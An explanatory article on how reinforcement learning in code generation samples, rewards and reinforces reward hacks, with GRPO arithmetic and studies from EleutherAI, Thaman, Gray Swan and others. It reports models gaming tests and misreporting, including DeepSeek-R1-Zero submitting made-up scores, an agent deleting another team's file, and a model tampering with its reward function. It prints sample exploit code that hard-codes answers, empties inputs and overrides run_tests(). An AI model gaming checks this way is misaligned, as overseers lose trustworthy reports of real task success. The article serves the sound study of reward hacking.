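# How reinforcement learning finds, or fails to find, reward hacks in code generation

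## How a coding model is trained by reward, and what discovering an exploit means

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Programming suits the method because a computer can easily score a program by running it against a set of tests and recording whether it passes. But tests check a program only on the inputs they contain, so a program can pass them without doing the job. Such a program is called a reward hack, or exploit, and training makes it more likely, just as it does a correct solution.

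Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, so a loophole in the tests has no effect if the model never writes a program that exploits it during training. Whether the model learns an exploit therefore depends partly on chance, and on the factors that make it more or less likely to write such a program.

### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The starting policy is the model before reinforcement learning begins. A training step starts with a prompt, here a programming problem, and the policy writes its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's standard vocabulary, in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current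 state with that token appended. The only randomness is in sampling the tokens, which means the same prompt can produce different programs. Each complete output is called a rollout.

A verifier then assigns the reward. For code it is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on given inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes one such set-up, used to train an open model for competitive programming. The training set held 24,000 problems. The policy wrote eight rollouts per problem, and each batch contained 1,024 rollouts covering 128 problems. Each problem had hundreds of tests on average, and a program earned +1 if it passed all of them. It earned −1 if it gave a wrong answer, ran for more than 15 seconds or exceeded 4 GB of memory on any test.

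The raw reward does not drive the update directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method behind most of the experiments on this subject, each rollout competes with the others from the same prompt. Its advantage A, which sets the direction and size of the update, follows from its reward r:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A group of four rollouts, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, gives these values:

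| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A lone success receives a larger push than one success among several. If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* (2025) add a small constant to it to make the result 0 rather than an undefined 0/0. Scoring a failure as 0 or −1 makes no difference, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread removes the scale.

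The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely in their context, and tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far a single step can move these probabilities. When each program gets a single reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the calculation contains no information about which line made the program pass.

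When every program in a group earns the same reward, the group produces no update, and such groups are common. For about 10,000 of Nous Research's 24,000 problems, every rollout from the starting policy, Qwen3-14B, was already correct. During training, Nous Research discarded groups that were entirely right or entirely wrong. For an earlier coding model, *DeepCoder-14B-Preview*, Agentica instead filtered part of the problem set by difficulty before training. Equal rewards can also keep an exploit from being reinforced. If one program in a group of four cheats and passes while the other three pass honestly, all four advantages are zero.

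Learning is harder when the reward is delayed or sparse. A delayed reward arrives only at the end of a long output or sequence of actions, while a sparse reward is one that almost no rollouts receive. Researchers often conflate the two. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe as sparse any reward that stays at zero until the last token. But the reward for an easy problem can be delayed without being sparse, because most rollouts receive it.

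### The reward as coded and the task as intended

Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns the sum of the squares of a list of numbers, and the prompt shows two tests: [1, 2, 3] should give 14 and [2, 5] should give 29. A policy might write this:

```
def sum_squares(nums):
    if nums == [1, 2, 3]:
        return 14
    if nums == [2, 5]:
        return 29
    return 0
```

If the verifier runs only the two visible tests, the program earns full reward, even though it returns 0 for [3, 4] and the correct answer is 25. A verifier that also ran a hidden test on [3, 4] would give the same program no reward. Whether hard-coding earns reward therefore depends on both the program and the verifier.

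*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward hack using two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward is 1 if the model really solves the task, and it is not used in training. A reward hack is a rollout with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so the true reward is exact and takes very little compute. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the checking code in another, and it can edit both. It can cheat by changing the target to something it can reach, or by rewriting the check so that it always returns True.

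Real software rarely offers such an exact true reward, so researchers use a substitute. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) compares each submitted patch with a reference fix. It counts a patch as an exploit if it passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference, and a task as hackable if it accepts such a patch. Neither definition depends on the model's intent, so an honest attempt with a bug that the tests miss counts as an exploit under both. This is the right choice for studying training dynamics, because the training update treats a lucky bug and a deliberate cheat alike, but it can mislead readers who take a hacking rate as a measure of bad intent.

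Hard-coding is one of many exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sorts the exploits of coding agents into 54 categories, including editing the tests, extending a time limit instead of speeding up the code, and abusing command-line tools. Each exploit has its own probability of appearing in a rollout.

### Why counting possible programs misleads

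A coding model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. Yang and colleagues give a vocabulary of 128,000 for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. With that vocabulary, a 300-token program is one of about 10^1532 possible sequences. Sampling uniformly at random from these sequences would produce neither an exploit nor a working solution in any feasible number of attempts.

Language models don't draw tokens uniformly, and Qwen3-14B could not have solved 10,000 competition problems every time if it did. Pre-training has concentrated the probability on text that looks like sensible code, so only a few tokens are likely at most positions. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a "rollout branching factor", the number of tokens that together hold the top 95% of the probability at a given position. Suppose that in a 300-token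 program, 270 positions have one likely token and 30 have two. There are then about a billion likely programs, rather than 10^1532. Many of those differ only in variable names or the order of two lines, so the number of distinct behaviours is even smaller.

The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A long program can therefore be unlikely even when each token is probably right. If each of 300 tokens has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a faultless program appears only about 5% of the time. But length barely matters when the additional tokens are nearly certain. Suppose that after the first line of the function, the policy gives a probability of 0.001 to an opening that compares the input with a visible test. After that opening, the rest of the exploit is copying numbers from the prompt, and each further token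 is close to certain. The full exploit then has a probability near one in a thousand, however many tokens it takes to write out.

The chance of discovering an exploit depends on the total probability of all the programs that carry it out. An exploit's base rate is the share of the starting policy's rollouts that contain it, and measured base rates differ enormously between models and exploits.

### Sampled, rewarded, reinforced

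"The model discovered the exploit" can mean that the exploit appeared in a rollout, that the verifier rewarded it, or that repeated updates then raised its probability until it became common. Each of these events can happen without the next. Researchers want exploits to surface so that they can study them, while developers want a wide search for good solutions without the exploits.

A model must sample an exploit before reward can reinforce it, and researchers cannot count on that happening. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and reports that hacking was harder than expected to elicit with reinforcement learning. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. A researcher whose model doesn't learn to hack has used up the computing budget and has nothing to study.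 Developers want to avoid exploits, but they draw many rollouts per problem to catch a rare good solution, and every extra rollout is also another chance to sample a rare exploit.

An exploit in a rollout does not always earn reward. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a hand inspection of 700 rollouts that a model trained with reinforcement learning produced on competition problems. Sixty contained a hacking pattern, and 56 of these hard-coded sample inputs and outputs. Of the 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, with the hard-coded samples left over beside it. These were evaluation rollouts, but if the last one had occurred in training, with the same advantage on every token, the update would have strengthened the useless hard-coding along with the algorithm that passed the tests.

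An exploit's acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the verifier rewards it, and this is the factor developers control most directly. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* reports that the developers rewarded a program only if it passed all the sampled tests within a time limit, to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests. Such a rule does little against a program that can edit the tests. Repairs are also easy to overrate. In the *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* experiments, a language-model judge reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but only one had. To study reward hacking, researchers often need a verifier with a known flaw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an environment in which the model can overwrite its evaluation tests,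 so that the team can induce hacking and compare remedies.

Reinforcement is the slow part, because one rewarded exploit shifts the probabilities only a little and the next batch may not contain another. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) model training as a repeated cycle of drawing behaviours from the current probabilities and then updating those probabilities. Their model also lets an outcome on one problem change behaviour on others, so an exploit rewarded on one problem can spread to problems where the policy had hardly ever produced it. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain a hack, and they find that the initial hacking rate alone does not determine when onset occurs.

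Developers care about onset because it limits how long they can usefully train. Closing every loophole in advance becomes harder as training environments grow more complex, and penalising the hacks that a monitor catches can teach a model to hide them. Researchers need an exploit to become common before they can measure how it affects the rest of the model's behaviour. One worry is that cheating on tests leads to wider misconduct.

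A final hacking rate near zero does not show why a model didn't learn to hack. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on their puzzle with both loopholes open, and only two learned to cheat. The other six improved at the arithmetic. They may never have written a cheating program, or they may have written a few that had no lasting effect on the policy. The right remedy depends on which happened, both for a researcher who wants more hacking and for a developer who wants to be sure of less.

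### Exploration, exploitation and the noun "exploit"

In reinforcement learning, exploration means testing new actions to see whether they earn reward, and exploitation means repeating the action that has earned the most so far. Too much exploration delays learning, and too little leaves the system stuck with a strategy that is better only than similar ones. A policy that finds a correct sorting algorithm and keeps writing it is exploiting, even though it isn't cheating. The noun "exploit", by contrast, always means a reward hack. A policy therefore finds its first hard-coded program through exploration, and if it later writes little else, it is exploiting that reward hack.

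A policy usually explores mainly through random token sampling, so it tries outputs to which it already gives some probability. Training tends to narrow that range further. Deng, Chen and colleagues gave three related models 640 attempts at each of 60 competition mathematics problems. The version trained with reinforcement learning found at least one correct answer for no more problems than the fine-tuned version it started from, and its answers were markedly less varied. If coding models behave the same way, an exploit that the starting policy almost never writes may be most likely to turn up early in the run.

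## How likely the starting model is to produce an exploit

An exploit's base rate can range from a large share of the starting policy's rollouts to fewer than one in a thousand, depending on the model, the exploit and the wording of the prompt.

### A sum over every way of writing the exploit

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting policy writes the output y when it receives the prompt x, and let E(x) be the set of all outputs that carry out a particular exploit on that prompt. The base rate on that prompt is

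b(x) = Σ π₀(y | x), summed over every y in E(x)

The base rate for a whole training set is the average of b(x) over its prompts.

The sum-of-squares problem has two visible tests, on [1, 2, 3] and [2, 5]. A program can hard-code the answers with if-statements, with a dictionary that maps each input to its output, or by checking only the length of the list, because the two test lists have different lengths. Each approach can be written in thousands of versions that differ in names and layout. If the policy cheats with if-statements in six of 10,000 rollouts, a dictionary in three and the length check in one, the base rate of hard-coding is 0.1%. This can be true even when no single version of the program has a probability above one in a million. A researcher who searched the same rollouts only for if-statements would report 0.06%, so two studies of the same model can disagree just because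 they define the exploit differently.

The average exploit rate can also hide large differences between prompts. A base rate of 0.1% might mean that the policy cheats in one of every thousand rollouts on every problem, or that it cheats in 10% of rollouts on 1% of problems and never on the rest. The expected number of exploits per training step is the same in both cases. But in the second case, a researcher who checks for the exploit by sampling 50 problems has about a 60% chance of picking none of the vulnerable ones, and would then wrongly conclude that the exploit never occurs.

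### Capability and propensity

Pretraining gives the model most of what it needs to write an exploit. The public code it learns from includes functions that return a fixed value as a placeholder, special cases for particular inputs, and documentation on how test frameworks decide whether a program has passed. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which makes it more likely to use some of this material and less likely to use other parts.

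Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour well beyond the training examples. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks whose prompts state how the reward will be calculated. Fine-tuning a model to hack tasks where hacking did only minor harm made it hack successfully much more often on tasks where the harm was serious.

The base rate b(x) depends on the prompt x. Adding the sentence "look for ways to pass the tests without solving the problem" changes the probability of every program the model might write, even though its weights stay the same. Varying the prompt is therefore a practical way to separate capability, the rate at which the model produces a working exploit when the prompt asks for one, from propensity, the rate at which it does so when the prompt only sets the task. For the starting policy, propensity is the base rate on ordinary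 training prompts.

A model with high capability and low propensity can cheat but rarely does so unasked, so reinforcement learning has few exploits to reward. If capability is also low, changing the prompt will not produce many more. Capability and propensity can also change separately during development. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. But being able to write a more sophisticated exploit does not by itself make a model write one more often.

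Researchers draw the line between capability and propensity in different places. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses "capability" for what ImpossibleBench measures, which is how often a model passes coding tasks that can only be passed with an exploit. It uses "propensity" for the rate of exploits on tasks that do have an honest solution. But a model that could cheat on an impossible task and doesn't would also score low on ImpossibleBench, so a low score may reflect low capability or low propensity. Comparing the same model with and without a request to cheat separates the two more cleanly.

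### EleutherAI's attempt to make a model learn hacking

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, encountered the gap between capability and propensity when it built djinn, a testbed for watching reward hacking emerge during training and testing ways to detect and prevent it. The group wanted to know whether removing the easy exploits would stop a model from learning the hard ones, and whether a few easily hackable problems in an evaluation set could serve as an early warning.

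Each of the 26 types of exploit in djinn's roughly 750 coding problems has its own flawed verifier, and a separate secure verifier checks whether the program really solves the problem. The easiest exploits only require the model to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the hardest depends on a verifier that works out the expected answer from the same input object that it has passed to the model's program. If the verifier runs the program first, the program can change the input before the verifier calculates the answer. On the sum-of-squares problem, such an exploit could look like this:

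```
def sum_squares(nums):
    nums.clear()
    return 0
```

The program empties the list and returns 0. The verifier then adds up the squares of the empty list, also gets 0, and passes the program. The exploit is shorter than most honest solutions to harder problems, but a model is unlikely to write it unless it has worked out that the verifier computes the expected answer after the program runs. EleutherAI therefore added hints to the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, so that a model could in principle deduce each exploit from the description.

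For the reinforcement learning runs, EleutherAI mainly chose the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba. These versions were fairly strong at coding and fitted the computing budget. Models from Meta's Llama family were much worse at finding exploits even when prompted to, so they also lacked the capability.

In some runs, EleutherAI's team gave the model a single attempt at each problem, and in others it gave the model feedback on its first attempt and let it try again. The team also varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings. None of these changes made the models learn to hack faster. Only a prompt that told them to look for hacks did, and the team decided against using such prompts because they bore too little resemblance to how developers train real coding models.

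The team measured hacking as the gap between the reward from the flawed verifier and the reward from the secure one. In one published run, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Even so, the gap overstates how much the model had learned about the intended exploits, because some flawed verifiers had too few tests. Genuine but buggy solutions passed these verifiers and then failed the secure one, and they made up many of the apparent hacks in the run. EleutherAI says that later versions of the dataset produce fewer such cases.

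Early exploits in a training run often look accidental in this way. Weaker programmers have a higher base rate of lucky bugs because they make more mistakes, but the base rate of an exploit such as emptying the input list depends on whether the model finds the flaw and uses it. Qwen 3 4B, the smallest model in EleutherAI's later experiments, failed to find many types of exploit. It still had a high pass rate on the type that relied on inadequate tests, because its attempts at a correct solution often broke on unusual inputs.

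### The fine-tuning comparison

After the reinforcement learning runs failed, EleutherAI tried a simpler experiment. It fine-tuned four models with ten passes over 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13 types. The models were Qwen 3 4B, Qwen 3 32B, and the 20-billion- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI. Because the test used only new exploit types, a model could not score high by copying an exploit from the training examples.

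| Model after fine-tuning | Exploits found when asked | Exploits found when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

GPT-OSS and Qwen were about equally capable. Without a request to cheat, GPT-OSS produced exploits roughly seven-tenths as often as it did with one, while Qwen did so less than one-seventh as often. Fine-tuning had taught both models something about exploits in general, but Qwen mostly used that knowledge when asked to cheat.

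Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. But Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find an exploit called "mock functionality replacement" only after fine-tuning. The training examples did not include this type, so training on other exploits had increased the models' ability to find exploits as well as their tendency to use them.

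EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's propensity to hack is slow to change, and that this also explains the failed reinforcement learning runs. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The runs mainly used the 8B and 14B models, while the comparison used the 32B model. The models in the table had also already practised hacking, so the figures are better evidence of how easily propensity changes than of an untouched model's base rate. A direct test would put GPT-OSS and Qwen through the same reinforcement learning runs. EleutherAI planned to continue with GPT-OSS 20B, mainly because it needed a model that would hack.

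### Rates across models

Benchmarks of finished models show a much wider spread. Thaman tested 13 models, released in 2024 and 2025, as agents that could run commands, write Python and edit files. The tasks came from four families: building a data pipeline, investigating server logs, speeding up code, and reconstructing data from several files. Thaman instructed the models to complete the task and did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman then used fixed rules to search the log of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the evaluation and faking the output of a skipped step.

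In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a classifier and report the classifier's performance. It read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never loaded the classifier. It then made up plausible scores and submitted them with an empty model file, and the script accepted the submission. Thaman's separate evaluation recalculated the results on hidden data and showed that the scores were made up.

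| Model | Task success | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded at almost the same rate, but only o3 exploited the evaluation, so general competence at these tasks cannot explain the spread in exploit rates. The two models may still have differed in their ability to find exploits, because task success measures that ability only indirectly.

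The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek developed V3 mainly by fine-tuning on examples, and R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman points out that the two models differ in all of their post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Within each company's models that Thaman tested, those with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher exploit rates, though they differ in other ways too.

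Thaman also reports the same gap in all four task families, but this adds only limited support. Each model attempted ten six-step instances of each family, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1 in 60, or 1.7%. The family rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%, so they cannot be simple proportions from the runs as Thaman describes them, and were presumably averaged in some way. The overall gap is large enough to remain credible despite this problem.

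Newer models differ even more. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. The four models with openly available weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%.

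These rates differ sharply even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1%, although the latter's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. In its announcement, Gray Swan reports rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models with the lowest rates.

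Gray Swan's definition of hacking is broader than cheating on code tests. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Comparing these figures with Thaman's therefore does not show that Claude models began to cheat more between version 4.5 and version 5.

### Why a finished model's rate is not a base rate

When a developer trains a released model further, these benchmark results may be a reasonable first guess at the base rates for the new run, because the released model is the starting policy. They are much less informative about the run that produced the released model.

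Training may have raised or lowered a finished model's propensity to exploit. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that reinforcement learning can lead a model to settle on unintended solutions that earn high reward. Thaman argues that safety-focused training before release normally suppresses such behaviour. A released model with a rate of 1% may have started at 1%, or it may have learned to cheat and then unlearned most of it. The 0.6% for DeepSeek's V3 is not R1-Zero's starting rate, because R1-Zero's training started from the base model, which Thaman did not test.

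Benchmark tasks also differ from training tasks, because researchers often build benchmarks with exploits that are easy to find. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues, 2025), for example, agents solve programming problems in an environment where they can easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. In a training environment, the exploits may be different or harder to find, and b(x) changes with these details. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had an exploit rate of 0% on Thaman's standard tasks, but rates of 1.8% and 1.2% on harder versions with the same loopholes. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, though no model's rate fell on the harder versions.

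Studies also differ in whether they count all attempted hacks or only successful ones. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that it first looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 in runs with suspiciously high scores. When its staff then read every run in three groups of tasks, they found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed. Shetty and Jain (2025) measured both quantities on tasks where a model has to speed up existing code. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks and 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests, so the tests let through about three hacks in five. For predicting what training will reinforce, the 30% corresponds to the base rate and the three-fifths to the acceptance rate.

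Errors in detecting cheating also affect the measured rates. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search its evaluation records for cheating, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. METR found that its methods flagged many runs that contained no cheating, so a person had to check the flagged runs.

Even a perfect benchmark would usually have too few runs to detect exploits that training would sample often. Thaman's results for the two Claude 4.5 models rule out a true rate above about 1.3%, but not a lower one. In a training batch of 1,024 rollouts, the size that Nous Research used, a rate of 1.3% would produce about 13 exploits per step. Researchers have measured a base rate of 0.09% for one test-overwriting exploit, which is about one rollout in 1,100. A benchmark of 250 runs would miss it about four times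 in five, while a training run with batches of 1,024 would sample it almost once per step on average.

### Whether a policy can learn what it never tries

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is a well-known source in AI safety for the argument that a policy cannot learn an exploit it never tries. Turner was arguing against the expectation that reinforcement learning will make a capable agent pursue reward for its own sake. Some support for that expectation comes from theorems showing that certain learning algorithms always end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly passes high values back to the situations that lead there. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, value iteration would eventually send the agent there.

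Turner replies that real agents do not meet the conditions of these theorems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so no sensible training method explores that way. Reward strengthens the decisions that led to it, and an agent that has never tried to take control of its reward signal has no such decisions to strengthen. An agent might still press its own reward button by accident early in training and then learn to press it again, so Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

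Turner's conclusion concerns what an agent values, and a model can hard-code test answers without valuing reward at all. The conclusion is also disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer gwern that many reinforcement learning algorithms do treat reward as their target. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. More recently, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* described a model that had hacked at a high rate during reinforcement learning. The model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader. It appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or way to earn high reward by misbehaving, and there was no evidence that it sought reward beyond the current task.

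The premise about exploration can be true even if the conclusion about values is false. For a group of rollouts y₁ to yₙ on a prompt x, and leaving out the clipping rule, a policy-gradient method changes the weights in proportion to

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of weight change that makes that rollout more likely. The sum includes only rollouts the policy has sampled, so an unsampled exploit contributes nothing, however much reward it would have earned.

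An exploit's probability can change even if the policy has never tried it. All outputs depend on the same weights, so a change that makes one program more likely also affects programs that resemble it. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, GPT-OSS 20B found about a quarter of the exploits in the test without being asked, although none of those exploit types had appeared in its fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning on examples is a different procedure from reinforcement learning, but both change shared weights, so a policy may acquire an untried exploit by first earning reward for a similar one. Whether this happens depends on the model, since the same fine-tuning produced little unprompted hacking in Qwen.

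If Gray Swan's measured rates carried over to a training environment, a batch of 1,024 rollouts would contain about eight hacks from the model with the lowest rate and more than 600 from the one with the highest. Developers of these models could not rely on the premise that the policy never tries to cheat. But those rates combine many kinds of hack, so any particular exploit may still be very rare. Turner's advice to keep the button out of reach is also hard to follow in coding environments, where the model may be able to edit the tests from the first rollout.

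Turner's essay mentions that starting from a pretrained language model would change the picture, and leaves that case unanalysed. The change is large, because a language model can reason its way to an exploit. Suppose that in 1% of rollouts the model writes a sentence such as "the checker only looks at the file format", and that half of those rollouts go on to cheat. Suppose also that only one in 10,000 of the other rollouts cheats. The base rate is then

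0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.5%, and 98% of the exploits come from rollouts that contain the sentence. The model has found the exploit through its knowledge of how checkers work, and random variation has only decided whether that thought occurred. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits by models whose reasoning was visible. Most of these rationales presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often reasoning led to the exploit.

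Developers who want to prevent an exploit can take some comfort from a low base rate, but only if they have measured it on their own training prompts. Researchers who want the exploit to appear can raise the rate in advance by seeding, or choose a model that hacks more readily. Researchers can also make a model avoid high-reward actions during training, so an exploit's absence from the rollouts does not prove that the model cannot produce it. EleutherAI gives no starting rates for the Qwen 8B and 14B models in its failed runs, so it is unclear whether they hardly ever tried the exploits or tried them and gained too little from the reward.

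## How a few rewarded samples become a habit, or never do

A model that did not learn to hack may have sampled too few exploits or learned too little from those it sampled. If researchers know the exploit's base rate, they can often tell which with simple arithmetic.

### How many exploits a run samples

Let p be an exploit's base rate, averaged over the training prompts, and let N be the number of rollouts per training step. Before training has changed the policy much, each step contains N·p exploits on average. If N·p is well below one, most steps contain none.

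GRPO compares rollouts only within a group, so it also matters how often a group contains an exploit. One rollout misses the exploit with probability 1 − p, and all G rollouts in a group miss it with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group contains at least one exploit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^G

When G·p is much smaller than one, this is close to G·p. At a base rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing an exploit, and doubling the group size almost doubles the chance. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses the same formula to explain why models rarely learn to recover from corrupted reasoning. Most groups contain no recovery, so their rewards are nearly identical and the update is mostly noise.

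An exploit that is the only success in its group has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 3.87 in a group of 16. This advantage is large, but it does not grow as the exploit becomes rarer. Halving the exploit's base rate halves the number of groups that contain it, so the expected effect on the policy also halves. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected learning signal shrinks in proportion to the pass rate as successes become rare.

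The formula holds only if the exploit is equally likely on every prompt. If the model cheats in 10% of rollouts on 1% of prompts and never on the others, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but only 0.8% of groups contain an exploit, rather than 1.6%. Those groups contain about two exploits on average. When a group has two exploits and no other successes, each exploit has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 3.87 for a single exploit.

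In their SimHack experiments on coding problems, Deng and colleagues found that drawing more rollouts per prompt can make hacking start earlier. They suggest that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

Training on a group that contains no exploit can also make the exploit less likely. Suppose honest programs pass 20% of the time and the exploit has a base rate of 0.09%. About 96% of groups of 16 then contain both honest passes and failures, but no exploit. The update makes the honest passes more likely, and since probabilities must add up to one, some other outputs become less likely, which can include the exploit. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses how rare correct solutions lose probability when a group fails to sample them. The same analysis applies to a rare exploit, because GRPO judges programs only by their rewards.

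A larger group can raise the chance of an update that misses the rare output. Very small groups often produce no update because all their rewards are equal, and very large groups usually contain the rare output, so the chance is highest in between. With the rates in this example, it peaks at groups of about 25 and is still 79% at groups of 256.

### An exploit with a base rate of 0.09%

Wong, Engels and Nanda's test-overwriting environment, from *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, provides the numbers for a check against real training runs. The environment grades a program by calling a function named run_tests(), which contains all the test cases. The prompt mentions this name but does not tell the model that it can define the function itself. If the model's code does so, the new definition replaces the original. On the sum-of-squares problem, an exploit could look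 like this:

```
def sum_squares(nums):
    return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

When the environment calls run_tests(), it runs the empty version the model wrote, so no test fails. Wong and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

They trained Qwen 3 4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. Each of the 200 steps used 16 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts in total. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its rollouts. The expected number per step is therefore

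256 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.23

or about one exploit every four or five steps. At this rate, there is a 95% chance that the exploit has appeared at least once by step 13, and by step 90 the model has produced it about 20 times. Wong and colleagues report that the model discovers the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By then the exploit has almost certainly been in the training data for a long time, and "discovery" here refers to the point at which it takes hold.

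After training, the model hacked on about 79% of its attempts at a separate set of test problems. In another 14% it solved the problem but defined run_tests() anyway, so it tried to replace the tests in about 93% of attempts. A copy trained on the same problems with the loophole closed hacked about 0% of the time, so ordinary coding practice does not explain the habit.

The figure of 20 only roughly estimates how many rewards the exploit needed. It may be too high for the early steps, because the 0.09% includes attempts that would not have earned reward. It is too low for the later steps, because each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. If the rate rose by the same percentage at every step and reached 5% at step 90, the run would have sampled about 280 exploits by then, most of them in the last 20 or 30 steps.

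The habit also had to spread from problem to problem. With 16 problems per step, the run takes 62 steps to go through all 992, so each problem comes up only about three times. If the model had learned to overwrite the tests only on problems where it had already done so, it would have had few chances to repeat the exploit. Defining run_tests() works the same way on every problem, which probably helped the habit spread. An exploit that depends on the details of one problem would spread less easily.

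### An exploit with a base rate of one in a million

The same run has 51,200 rollouts over its 200 steps. If the base rate were one in a million, the expected number of exploits would be 0.05, and the chance of sampling even one would be about 5%. Reaching a 95% chance would take about three million rollouts, or 11,700 steps. Even a run that sampled the exploit would probably do so only once, so whether the exploit became a habit would depend on a single update.

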